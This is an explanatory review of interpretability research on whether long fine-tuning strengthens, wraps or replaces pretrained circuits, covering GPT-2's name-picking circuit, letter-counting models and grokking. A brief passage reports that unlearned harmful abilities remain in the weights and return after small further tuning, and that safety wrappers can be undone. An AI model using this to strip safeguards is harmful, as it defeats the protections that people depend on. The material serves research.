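# Do training length and dataset size decide whether fine-tuning reorganizes a pretrained model's circuits?

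## What a circuit is and what would count as reorganizing one

Fine-tuning is the further training of a pretrained neural network. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast quantity of text. Developers then train it for a shorter time on a smaller dataset, so that it follows instructions, does arithmetic or avoids certain subjects. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network computes, and changes them.

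Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out which parts of a network compute what. Its researchers have traced some abilities of pretrained models to small sets of internal parts, which they call circuits. If fine-tuning on four thousand examples changes a model's answers, do the old circuits still run, and does that depend on whether training lasts fifty times as long? Anyone who relies on fine-tuning to remove a dangerous ability needs to know, and so does anyone who hopes that an analysis of the original model still holds for the tuned one.

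### A circuit that picks the right name

A circuit for a task is the subset of a model's attention heads and MLP layers, with the edges between them, that carries out the task. An edge is a connection through which one component's output feeds another. An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and an MLP transforms the information at each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, and every later component reads from that sum. The best-studied circuit is in GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, which has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP.

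In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", where the next word should be "Rebecca", the indirect object. They measured success by the logit difference, which is the raw score the model assigns to the right name minus the score for the wrong one. Over 100,000 such sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

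The circuit works by elimination. Duplicate token heads at the second "Mark" attend to the first "Mark" and write a signal that this name has occurred before, and where. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) at the final word, "to", collect that signal and pass it to the name mover heads, so the name mover heads attend less to "Mark". They attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

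The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, and two of the other classes make it harder to study how circuits change. Negative name mover heads lower the right answer's score. Backup name mover heads do not normally move the name to the output, but when Wang, Variengien and colleagues disabled every regular name mover, the backups took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%. So a network can have a spare route for a task before any fine-tuning.

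### Finding circuits and comparing them

Wang, Variengien and colleagues found their circuit by hand, working backwards from the output with a technique they named path patching. They ran the model on a sentence, then on a copy with three unrelated names in it. They then repeated the first run but substituted the activations from the altered sentence along one path, such as from a single head straight to the output. If the logit difference dropped sharply, the path carried information needed for the task. They found three name mover heads in layers 9 and 10 by patching direct paths to the output. They then patched the paths into the part of those heads that sets where they attend, and found four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8. Going back one more step led them to the duplicate token heads.

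This is slow. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and testing each one takes a separate run. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the normal input, $z'_u$ is its output on a corrupted input (the wrong names, say), and $\nabla_v L$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. The score approximates how much the loss would change if the corrupted output replaced the normal one. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield a score for every edge.

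The estimate goes wrong when the slope is flat at the normal input but a real substitution would change the loss a good deal. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) addressed this with edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the slope over several points on the straight line between the corrupted input and the normal one. They found five points enough. On subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" followed by "are"), the plain method found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges, because it missed the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP.

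Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's performance. Researchers measure it by feeding corrupted activations through every edge outside the circuit, or by replacing outside components with their average output, and scoring what performance remains. The name-picking circuit reaches 87% of the full model's logit difference. However, papers compute faithfulness percentages with different formulas. Hanna and colleagues use $(m - b')/(b - b')$, where $m$ is the circuit's score, $b$ the full model's score on normal inputs and $b'$ its score on corrupted ones. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses $1 - |b - m|/b$. If a model scores 0.9, its circuit 0.7 and the corrupted run 0.6, the first formula gives 33% and the second gives 78%.

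A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. If a model has two parallel routes and either one suffices, a circuit containing only one of them will still score well on faithfulness. Wang, Variengien and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect their circuit and the full model differently. For some sets, the logit differences of the two were 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference.

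Most studies compare the circuits of two models, or of one model at two points in training, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose a circuit has 1,000 edges before fine-tuning and 1,000 afterwards, with 700 edges in common. The two versions contain 1,300 distinct edges in total, so their similarity is 700/1,300, or 0.54, even though 70% of the original edges remain.

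The same calculation can be applied to nodes, the components themselves, and usually gives higher figures. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for different tasks within GPT-2 small and found node similarity of at least 0.25 for every pair, while edge similarity was often between 0.05 and 0.15. The circuit for naming the country of a capital and the circuit for naming a category (diamonds are gems) had a node similarity of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. Moderate overlap therefore doesn't establish whether one circuit can perform the other's task, which has to be tested by running it on that task. Overlap figures are also noisy, since circuits extracted twice from the same unchanged model need not match exactly.

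### What "longer" means

People measure training length in at least four units (epochs, gradient updates, examples and tokens), and which of two runs is longer can depend on the unit. An epoch is one pass over the fine-tuning set. A gradient update is one adjustment of the weights, computed from one batch of examples, and a run's update budget is its total number of updates. With 4,000 examples, 5 epochs and a batch size of 16, the model sees 20,000 examples and training takes 1,250 updates. A run over 20,000 different examples, each seen once, also takes 1,250 updates at that batch size. If every example is 50 tokens long, both runs process a million tokens, but the first run's dataset contains only 200,000. Making the first run fifty times longer means 250 epochs and 62,500 updates on the same 4,000 examples.

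The fourth unit is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. With Adam, the usual optimizer, each update changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so this product is a crude upper limit on how far any weight can move. At a learning rate of 0.00001, 1,250 updates can change a weight by up to about 0.0125. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the limit is about 0.125.

Two of the main studies of circuits under fine-tuning show how much it matters whether training length is measured in epochs or updates. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) tuned GPT-2 small on 6,360 name-picking sentences in batches of 10, or 636 updates per epoch, for up to 100 epochs, or 63,600 updates. Wang, Hu and colleagues tuned larger models on arithmetic with at most 4,000 training examples per task. They made one update for every four batches of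 8, so an epoch was about 125 updates and a full run of two to four epochs was at most 500. The first epoch of the name-picking study therefore contains more updates than any complete run in the arithmetic study.

Learning rates complicate the comparison further. Chhabra and colleagues used 0.00001. Wang, Hu and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them, at a rate of about 0.0003. Because the two rates apply to different parameters, multiplying each rate by the number of updates doesn't put the studies on a common scale either.

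### Amplification, wrapper, reorganization

Fine-tuning may change a model's behavior through different kinds of internal change. In amplification, the same components perform the same functions but affect the output more strongly. The natural test for this is to run the original model's circuit alone inside the tuned model. Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned a model for three epochs on name-picking sentences, then measured a logit difference of 11.56 for the tuned model and 11.50 for its newly extracted circuit. Components missing from the original circuit accounted for about 2.2 of the new circuit's logit difference, and the heads that already did the task accounted for the other four-fifths or so.

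Another test is cross-model activation patching, which runs both models on the same input and copies the output of one component from the tuned model into the original. Prakash and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, used it to compare Meta's Llama-7B with two fine-tuned descendants on entity tracking, which means keeping track of which object is where in a passage. Copying the outputs of one group of attention heads, which they call value fetchers, raised the original model's performance to that of the tuned models. The improvement was therefore in a step the original model already had.

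Some papers use "amplification" more loosely than the definition above. Chhabra and colleagues include new components that duplicate an old function, and also existing components that change function. In their study, one backup name mover, head 10 in layer 10, behaved as a regular name mover after three epochs, and its direct contribution to the answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8. Under the strict definition, that change of function is a small reorganization inside a circuit that otherwise only grew stronger. Part of the disagreement in this literature is about how to classify such cases.

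A wrapper is a small, localized change that makes an intact pretrained capability seem altered or gone. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* with a toy case, a small transformer pretrained to count letters in strings, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned to count b. The fine-tuning strings often or always had exactly one more b than a, so a model could succeed by counting a and adding one. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, the model seemed to lose its ability to count a, but removing 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability and did corresponding damage to its ability to count b. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the fine-tuned model's internal activations, could still recover the count of a.

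Jain and colleagues also used reverse fine-tuning, in which they retrained the tuned model on its original task and compared its recovery with the progress of a control that never had the ability. They trained small models to write children's stories with plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop including the twists. One of the tuned models wrote twists in 12% of its stories, the same share as a control that had seen no twists in pretraining. After 30 updates of retraining, the tuned model wrote twists in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 300 updates, the figures were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 the control had caught up. The tuned model's faster recovery is good evidence that something survived fine-tuning, but it doesn't show which heads or neurons carried it.

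A bypass is similar to a wrapper. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues on direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In that work, training left a pretrained ability in place but routed around it, so someone who looked only at the model's answers would conclude that the ability was gone.

Reorganization is the strongest claim. It means that different components, connections or functions carry out the task after the change, and that an intervention on the network shows this. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) gives a clear example from pretraining. It follows subject–verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1B, a model with public checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The model learned agreement early. Information about whether the subject is singular or plural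 travelled mainly through head 7 of layer 15 at first, and later mainly through head 7 of layer 13. Neurons that had fed the first head began to feed both as the second took over.

Showing that fine-tuning reorganized a circuit takes several results. The original circuit, run alone in the tuned model, should no longer do the task. Disabling its components should leave the tuned model's performance on the task largely intact, while disabling the newly found components should destroy it. The same tests must also be run on the original model, because backup heads can compensate for disabled ones. GPT-2 small can already do the task without any of its name movers, so a tuned model that can do the same isn't evidence of reorganization by itself. Few studies run all these tests. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), for instance, scores how necessary and how sufficient each head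 is, and reports that supervised fine-tuning reorganizes heads broadly while reinforcement learning retains up to 15.8 percentage points more of the original circuit at peak performance on the new task. This kind of retention measures overlap, so it doesn't show whether the remaining heads could still do the original task.

Researchers have proposed three accounts of how fine-tuning changes a circuit over time. In the first, which Chhabra and colleagues defend for runs of up to 100 epochs, longer training strengthens the existing circuit and adds copies of its parts. In the second, long training abruptly replaces the old circuit late in the run. This account is based on an analogy with grokking, in which small networks fit their training data and generalize only much later. In the third, which draws on the arithmetic experiments of Wang, Hu and colleagues, rewiring begins in the first epoch,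 mainly in the edges, and slows as training continues.

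## The view that long fine-tuning strengthens existing circuits

The view that long fine-tuning strengthens existing circuits rests mainly on two studies. Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on name-picking, a task it could already do, and concluded that training strengthens the circuit "without introducing novel mechanisms, even in longer training scenarios". Jain and colleagues fine-tuned small models on tasks that differed from the ones they had learned, and concluded that fine-tuning "rarely alters the underlying model capabilities". If both are right, even a model trained fifty times as long keeps its original circuits, either strengthened or hidden by a small change.

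### One hundred epochs on a familiar task

Chhabra and colleagues generated their 6,360 sentences from 15 templates filled with 100 first names and 20 common words for places and objects. They trained the model on these sentences by ordinary next-token prediction. At seven points between 1 and 100 epochs, they searched for the circuit again with path patching, the method that Wang, Variengien and colleagues had used on the original model. They then ran the new circuit and the original GPT-2 circuit inside the tuned model, each in isolation. The difference between the two scores is the contribution of the components that only the new circuit has.

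| Epochs | Updates | Full model | New circuit | Original circuit | Share from new components | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 636 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 5.02 | 19% | 1.92% |
| 3 | 1,908 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 9.30 | 19% | 1.95% |
| 10 | 6,360 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 13.78 | 10% | 1.98% |
| 15 | 9,540 | 16.77 | 16.73 | 15.82 | 5% | 2.08% |
| 25 | 15,900 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 19.08 | 2% | 2.25% |
| 50 | 31,800 | 22.87 | 22.75 | 22.40 | 1.5% | 2.41% |
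| 100 | 63,600 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 26.24 | 1.5% | 2.68% |

The scores are average logit differences. The original circuit's scores and the shares were calculated from the published figures by subtraction and division. Chhabra and colleagues call the last column "sparsity" without defining it. It is presumably the percentage of the model's connections in the circuit.

Before fine-tuning, the full model's logit difference was 3.56, which means it typically gave the right name odds of about 35 to 1 over the wrong one. After three epochs the odds were about 100,000 to 1. The model could hardly get better at choosing between the two names after that, so later increases in the logit difference reflect greater confidence. The logit difference kept growing steadily, by 3.4 from epoch 25 to epoch 50 and by 4.0 from epoch 50 to epoch 100.

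If training gradually replaced the original circuit with a new one, the share from new components should rise. It was 19% after one epoch and after three, then fell to about 1.5%. By epoch 100 the original circuit, running alone, reproduced 98% of the tuned model's logit difference, compared with 87% in the untuned GPT-2. The old analysis therefore describes the heavily trained model better than the untuned one.

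Meanwhile the circuit kept growing, by about 40% in relative terms, so the components that joined late had very little effect on the answer. They may be redundant copies of old components, or an artifact of searching by hand, since a component needs only a small measurable effect to be included.

Two features of the method make the table less conclusive than it looks. Chhabra and colleagues define the logit difference as an average over the fine-tuning sentences, so the figures don't show how much of the growth carries over to new sentences. They also look for the circuit by following the known one backwards from the output, which is better for finding old roles than for finding a different kind of route. The high faithfulness scores are some reassurance, but a faithful circuit can still leave out a parallel route.

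### How the circuit gets stronger

Chhabra and colleagues trace the amplification to three changes. In the simplest, heads outside the original circuit begin to perform the functions of heads inside it, which accounts for the 19% in the early epochs.

Most of the gain comes from the original heads performing the same functions more strongly. The clearest example is head 9 in layer 9, one of the name movers. After fine-tuning, it attended much less to the repeated name and wrote the other name more strongly into the residual stream. To check that this mattered, the researchers copied each head's attention pattern, which records only where the head attends, from the tuned model into the original one. This raised the original model's score, so part of the improvement comes from the original circuit's heads attending to more useful positions.

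They also disabled whole groups of original heads, which reduced the logit difference far more in the tuned model than in GPT-2. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they measured the absolute reduction, and after three epochs the tuned model's logit difference was already more than three times GPT-2's before any heads were disabled.

Chhabra and colleagues were surprised that the negative name movers, which push the right answer's score down, also grew stronger and stayed strong through 100 epochs. If training simply selected whatever helped, it would have weakened these heads. The researchers connect the result to earlier work on self-repair, the tendency of other heads to compensate when one head stops working. The negative name movers play a part in this.

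The remaining change is that backup name movers turn into regular ones, as head 10 in layer 10 did. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), a study of what a finite set of experiments can establish about how a network computes, lists this head among the backup name movers of the published circuit, so the table above counts it as an old component. A head can change its job inside the original circuit without changing the share from new components. The 1.5% at epoch 100 therefore doesn't measure how many of the old components still do what they did before.

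Self-repair itself also changed with training. Chhabra and colleagues measured it for head 9 in layer 9 with the relation

$$\Delta\text{logit} \approx -DE_{\text{head}} + \text{self-repair}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit difference when they disable the head, and $DE_{\text{head}}$ is the head's direct contribution to the answer. If the head contributes 3 and disabling it costs only 1, other heads have made up the other 2. Self-repair grew linearly with training and then shifted abruptly. They suggest that dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and a growing number of backup heads caused this, and they leave the explanation to future work. It is the closest thing to a sudden change in their clean-data runs. It also bears on replacement, because a model that compensates better for the loss of a head depends less on that head.

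To test whether the result needs a dataset made entirely of name-picking sentences, they mixed the 6,360 sentences with about 213,000 children's stories and trained for one epoch. The logit difference reached 13.51, against 6.32 for one epoch on the sentences alone, though the model saw each sentence once in both runs. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but the mixed run made roughly 22,000 updates, compared with 636, and children's stories contain many sentences with two named characters. Three publicly available versions of GPT-2, tuned by others on instructions, mathematics and Wikipedia text, had logit differences of 5.39, 4.5 and 3.46. The last is slightly below the original model's, so fine-tuning on unrelated text doesn't always amplify this circuit. In all four models, the circuit still made up 1.92% to 1.95% of the network and reproduced at least 96.8% of the full model's score.

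### Training on wrong answers and back again

One would expect fine-tuning to amplify the existing circuit when using that circuit lowers the training loss. Chhabra and colleagues also tried data on which using it raises the loss. They made three corrupted versions of the dataset, each the same size as the original, and trained on them with the same settings.

In the Name Moving version, a random name replaces the correct last word, so "Mark gave flowers to" ends with "Stephanie", who appears nowhere else in the sentence. After three epochs, the model's logit for the correct name was barely higher than for other names. For a sentence about John and Mary, "Mary" had a logit of 21.70 and "Elizabeth" 21.40, with several other names close behind. The gap shrank further with more training. The name movers had stopped copying the correct name because the S-inhibition heads, which act one step earlier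 and normally steer them away from the repeated name, now steered them away from both names.

In the Subject Duplication version, the sentence ends with the repeated name, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06 in five epochs, or 3,180 updates. The name movers switched to promoting the repeated name, the negative name movers switched from suppressing the correct name to suppressing the repeated one, and the S-inhibition heads stopped having any significant effect. The third version replaced the second mention of the repeated name with a new name, which caused no measurable change in the circuit.

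Chhabra and colleagues describe these changes as localized because almost all of them occurred in heads of the original circuit. A few new heads also appeared, such as head 11 in layer 8, which carried the repeated name to the output. Even so, the heads that reversed what they copy and suppress changed function, which meets the definition of reorganization. Three to five epochs on these corrupted sentences changed the circuit's functions more than 100 epochs on correct ones did. In this study, the behavior being trained mattered far more than the length of training.

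Chhabra and colleagues then retrained the corrupted models on the clean sentences, for three epochs after Name Moving and five after Subject Duplication. Both performance and the circuit recovered. The name movers copied the right name again, more strongly than in the original GPT-2, and the recovered circuits had faithfulness scores of 95% and 96%. The paper calls this neuroplasticity. It had no control model that had never had the circuit, so the speed of recovery doesn't by itself show that the circuit survived the corruption. The return of the same heads to the same jobs is better evidence, although a network whose heads already read and write names might rediscover that solution because it is the nearest one.

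A second task gave the same pattern. GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1717 to the year 17" with a later year, using attention heads that pick up the starting year and MLPs that raise the scores of the years after it. Three epochs of fine-tuning roughly doubled how strongly one of these heads, head 1 in layer 9, marked the starting year, from 17.31 to 36.72 on average, and left its behavior otherwise similar. Three epochs of training on sentences in which wars end before they begin then reversed the model's preference. Most of the attention heads dropped out of the circuit, and an important MLP began to favor earlier years. After three epochs of retraining on correct sentences, head 1 in layer 9 was back in the circuit and the MLP favored later years again. Comparing the circuit's edges right after the corrupted training would have shown a large loss, although about the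 same amount of further training undid it.

### Counting with a planted shortcut

Jain and colleagues built models whose abilities they controlled, so that they would know exactly what a model could do before fine-tuning. Most of their results come from a transformer with about 3 million parameters, which they trained for up to 200,000 updates on strings of letters from a formal grammar. Markers at the start of each string indicated which of five counting and indexing tasks to do, and on which letter. They then fine-tuned the model only to count the letter b, for 10,000 updates in batches of 96 strings.

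The researchers varied how many of the pretraining examples involved counting b. In one version, 99.9% of the examples for each task concerned a and 0.1% concerned b, and after pretraining the model counted b correctly only 27% of the time. In another, the split was 50% a, 30% b and 20% c, and the model counted b almost perfectly before fine-tuning.

The planted shortcut was the rule that b appears exactly one more time than a, which Jain and colleagues applied to none, half, 80% or all of the fine-tuning strings. If $f(x)$ is the number of a's in the string $x$, the wrapper is $g(n) = n + 1$, and $g(f(x))$ gives the number of b's whenever the string obeys the rule. They call an old ability strongly relevant if some such wrapper gives right answers on the whole new task, and weakly relevant if it does so only on the fine-tuning examples.

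When every string followed the rule, the model with little practice at counting b learned the shortcut. At a learning rate of 0.00001, it finished with 100% accuracy on strings that followed the rule and 0% on strings that didn't. When half the strings broke the rule, the same model reached 98% on such strings, so it had learned to count b properly. Fine-tuning can teach something new, even in the study that introduced the wrapper, and whether the model learned to count b or used the shortcut depended on the data.

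Jain and colleagues restored the model's ability to count a's by deleting 5 to 15 neurons. They used the product of each neuron's weights and gradients to compute how much the neuron was raising the loss on the old task, and deleted the worst neurons first. Because this method selects neurons whose removal helps the old task, some improvement is expected. But deleting so few neurons could not have restored the ability if fine-tuning had dismantled the old computation.

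They also trained linear probes on the output of each of the model's six blocks. In most settings the count of a became readable at about the same depth as in the pretrained model. It became harder to read only when the learning rate was 0.00001 and the model had seen little of b in pretraining.

Reverse fine-tuning retrained the model to count a at a lower learning rate than in fine-tuning. The control was a model that had learned to count b in pretraining and had never learned to count a. Models with a strongly relevant ability recovered in 100 to 1,000 updates, and those with a weakly relevant one took about 3,000. The control needed 4,500, and learned to count a only at the higher of the two learning rates tried. This is convincing evidence that the models with a strongly relevant ability had kept it. The models with a weakly relevant ability needed two-thirds of the control's training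 time, so they had kept some of it, but perhaps not much.

Jain and colleagues also ran two harder tests. In the first, they trained the model to answer wrongly, giving the count of b whenever a string called for the count of a. Reverse fine-tuning recovered the old ability about as fast as before. In the second, they pretrained a model with three different markers that all meant "count", then fine-tuned it to count b using only one of them. If pretraining had included enough practice at counting b, the model still counted a perfectly, without retraining, when a string began with either of the other two markers.

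### Stories without twists

Jain and colleagues also ran the test with plot twists in children's stories, because a 3-million-parameter model that counts letters is very different from a language model. The story models had 91 million parameters and 12 layers, about the size of GPT-2 small, and wrote stories on request.

The researchers tried three ways of removing twists. One filtered out every story with a twist. Another also attached the instruction to include a twist to stories without one, which teaches the model to ignore the instruction. The third attached the twist instruction to stories with foreshadowing instead. After filtering alone, at the higher learning rate, 44% of the model's stories still had twists. Thirty updates of reverse fine-tuning raised that to 81%, compared with 31% for the control that had seen no twists in pretraining.

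These percentages are noisy. Nearly all are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each came from about 16 stories, so one story would change a percentage by about six points. In one case, the share of twists fell from 88% after 30 updates to 50% after 300. The loss curves are steadier. The tuned models' loss on stories with twists fell within 30 to 300 updates to a level the control never reached. Linear probes for the presence of a twist lost very little accuracy at the lower learning rate and slightly more at the higher one.

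Later studies found the same quick recovery in other kinds of model. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) studied models that control robots from images and written instructions. After learning new tasks in sequence, the pretrained model regained its best performance on old tasks in under 10% of the original training steps, while a model without pretraining often needed as many steps as the first time. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) trained language models to forget everything outside one chosen domain. Further tuning on just 400 general instruction examples then raised the success rate of attempts to elicit harmful answers to about 40%. The paper concludes that the harmful abilities were suppressed but still present in the weights. Jain and colleagues had warned that a developer can accidentally remove a safety wrapper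 while tuning the model for something unrelated.

### Where the learning rate changed the computation

Jain and colleagues' appendices contain the main exceptions to their conclusion. Some of their experiments used Tracr, which converts a hand-written program into the weights of a transformer, so the researchers know every step of the computation in advance. They fine-tuned these compiled models for 10,000 updates at learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1.

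One compiled model counted the a's in a string by attending to each one. After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01 to count b's instead, it attended to the b's but kept attending to the a's, and reverse fine-tuning restored the old ability. Fine-tuning at 0.1 distorted the old computation, and reverse fine-tuning couldn't restore it. However, when every string obeyed the planted rule, the model kept attending to the a's even at 0.1, presumably because counting them still helped.

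Another compiled model found the fifth-largest letter in a string by sorting the letters in its first block and reading the fifth position in its last block. Fine-tuning then trained it to output the letter at a different position in the sorted order. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the model kept its sorting step, changed only the reading step, and reached 91% accuracy. At 0.001 and 0.01, training damaged the sorting step, and accuracy ended at 28% and 53%. At 0.1, training also damaged the sorting step, but accuracy reached 99%, so the model had presumably found another way to do the task. This is the closest either study came to a true reorganization, and it occurred when the learning rate increased while training length stayed fixed.

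In the grammar-trained models, the effect of fine-tuning depended on both its length and the learning rate. The figures below are accuracies at the old task, counting a, for the model that had plenty of practice counting b and was fine-tuned on strings without the planted rule.

| Learning rate | After 1,000 updates | After 10,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 98.9% | 14.7% |
| 0.00001 | 100% | 97.5% |

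At a learning rate of 0.000001, the model still scored 99.9% after 10,000 updates. An experiment limited to 1,000 updates would have shown little effect of learning rate, and one limited to the lower rates would have shown little effect of training length. Pretraining length also mattered. Under the same conditions, a model pretrained for 50,000 updates fell to 73.7%, while the one pretrained for 200,000 scored 97.5%.

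*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that once the learning rate is low enough, the number of steps needed to reach a given loss on the new task is inversely proportional to the rate. By that relationship, 1,000 updates at 0.0001 should do about as much as 10,000 at 0.00001, and the table's figures for these settings are close, at 98.9% and 97.5%. With the planted rule in every string, the figures were 49.5% and 41.2%. The match isn't general, since models whose pretraining was 90% a and 10% b gave 99.8% and 13.5%. Still, a good part of what Jain and colleagues report as an effect of learning rate is probably an effect of how far training moved the weights, and a longer run also moves them further.

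The drop to 14.7% was mostly a drop in behavior. Reverse fine-tuning at lower learning rates revived counting in the grammar-trained models even after fine-tuning at 0.0001. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) tested whether longer fine-tuning makes revival slower. It trained networks on a grammar, then fine-tuned them on a version with some rules deleted. The study took checkpoints from throughout fine-tuning, retrained them on the original grammar, and counted the steps until they used the deleted rules 45% of the time, close to the original rate of 50%. The number of steps rose with the length of fine-tuning for rules at every level of the grammar.

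Relearning time began to rise while linear probes could still read the deleted rules almost perfectly. The study attributes the rise to suppression, meaning that fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable and retraining had to undo this first. Relearning the simplest rules took longer than learning them from a random start. Slow recovery is therefore poor evidence that an ability is gone, though fast recovery is still good evidence that it survived. The wrapper that suppresses an ability evidently gets stronger with training, even where the ability is intact.

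### Familiar tasks and small models

Chhabra and colleagues chose a task that GPT-2 small already did well. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports about 80% accuracy for the model on name-picking, lower than the 99.3% that Wang, Variengien and colleagues reported, probably because its scoring was stricter. When a model already does a task well, strengthening the existing circuit is the quickest way to reduce the loss. Jain and colleagues also mostly used tasks close to those their models had already learned. Both studies therefore tested cases where strengthening was most likely.

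A partial reply is that Jain and colleagues did include a model that could barely count b, and it learned to do so while keeping some trace of how to count a. But recovery was slowest in that setting, and the probes lost accuracy. Similarly, *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves, for a simple kind of network, that fine-tuning can add a neuron for a feature absent from pretraining, using a number of examples that grows only linearly with input size. The network keeps its old ability, which fits the wrapper picture, but it also gains one it did not have before. Wang, Hu and colleagues used arithmetic tasks that their models did badly at first, and found much larger changes in the circuit's edges.

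It is less clear whether this view holds for larger models. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and the models that count letters are smaller still. Prakash and colleagues found the same strengthening of existing parts for entity tracking in Llama-7B, which is some evidence that the result scales. But in *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's mathematics accuracy fell drastically after it was tuned on medical questions, and 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task examined had a collapse on at least one benchmark. These collapses don't show that the circuits are gone, and the paper aims to recover the lost abilities without retraining. It separates the change in the weights into a few strong directions that carry the new skill and a broad remainder that looks like random noise. It attributes much of the harm to other abilities to this diffuse remainder,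 which, unlike a wrapper of a few neurons, would be hard to undo by deleting a dozen neurons.

GPT-2 small did not replace its name-picking circuit during 100 epochs (63,600 updates) of fine-tuning on 6,360 sentences at a learning rate of 0.00001, since the original circuit alone still produced 98% of the effect. Although the checkpoints were far apart, a lasting replacement at epoch 60 would still have been visible at epoch 100. The run can't exclude the possibility that a second route developed alongside the first, because a circuit can be sufficient without being necessary. The increase in self-repair is a reason to check. The decisive test would be to disable the whole original circuit in the epoch-100 model and measure how much performance remains.

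The run also can't show the effect of dataset size, which never varied, and it is weak evidence about the kind of late change seen in grokking. There, a network that has memorized its training set can still find a better solution. GPT-2 small started with a solution that already worked on new sentences, and after three epochs it had almost no errors left to learn from. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights and often drives the late change in grokking, was also weak. Chhabra and colleagues set it to 0.1, so with the usual form of the optimizer each update shrinks a weight by a fraction of 0.00001 × 0.1, or one part in a million. Over 63,600 updates, that removes at most about 6% of a weight if nothing else changes it.

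## The view that long training eventually replaces one circuit with another

GPT-2 small kept its name-picking circuit through 100 epochs of fine-tuning. In much smaller networks, though, researchers have watched one circuit take over from another long after training seemed to have finished. The effect is grokking, and the networks started from random weights and learned arithmetic puzzles. The view that long fine-tuning eventually replaces a pretrained circuit extrapolates from them. The argument has five steps:

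1. A network can fit its training set with one circuit and later switch to another, with training accuracy near 100% the whole time. Experiments show this, but only in small networks trained from scratch.
2. Since almost no training errors remain, something else must drive the switch, either weight decay or a slow change in the network's internal features. The evidence again comes from small networks.
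3. The size of the dataset determines which circuit wins. Researchers have shown this for modular arithmetic and similar puzzles.
4. A pretrained model that fits a small fine-tuning set within a few epochs is in the same position as a small network that has just memorized its training set. This is an assumption, and a doubtful one, because the pretrained model may have fitted the data with a circuit that already generalizes.
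5. Fine-tuning that goes on for long enough will therefore replace the pretrained circuit, late and abruptly. This is a prediction, and experiments on small networks can't confirm it.

### A million updates to learn division

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained two-layer transformers with about 400,000 parameters to fill in missing entries in tables. One table was for division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 as the hours on a clock do after 12. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it had to learn from the examples how the numbers relate.

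The network trained on half of the table, about 4,660 equations, and answered nearly all of them correctly within 1,000 updates. On the other half, it showed almost no sign of generalizing before update 100,000 and reached near-perfect accuracy only around update 1,000,000. At the study's usual batch size of 512, a million updates is about 110,000 epochs.

Smaller training sets lengthened the wait for generalization. For a table of ways to combine rearrangements of five objects, with 25–30% of the entries in the training set, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median wait by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would make the wait five to eight times as long. With plenty of data the wait disappeared, and accuracy on new equations rose together with training accuracy. On some operations, such as $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the network never generalized within its update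 budget, even with 95% of the table in the training set, so long training doesn't guarantee a switch.

Of the settings Power and colleagues tried, weight decay most reduced the number of examples needed to generalize, by more than half compared with most of the others. But their million-update run used no weight decay, because they wanted to show how late generalization can begin. Any theory that explains grokking by weight decay must also account for that run.

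### Two circuits in one network

Accuracy can't show whether a network has changed its method. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, determined this by reverse-engineering a one-layer transformer that had learned to add modulo 113. They trained it with strong weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs and computed each update from the whole training set, so one epoch was one update.

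The trained network adds by rotating around a circle. It turns the numbers $a$ and $b$ into angles, adds the angles, and gives each candidate answer $c$ a logit of roughly

$$\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

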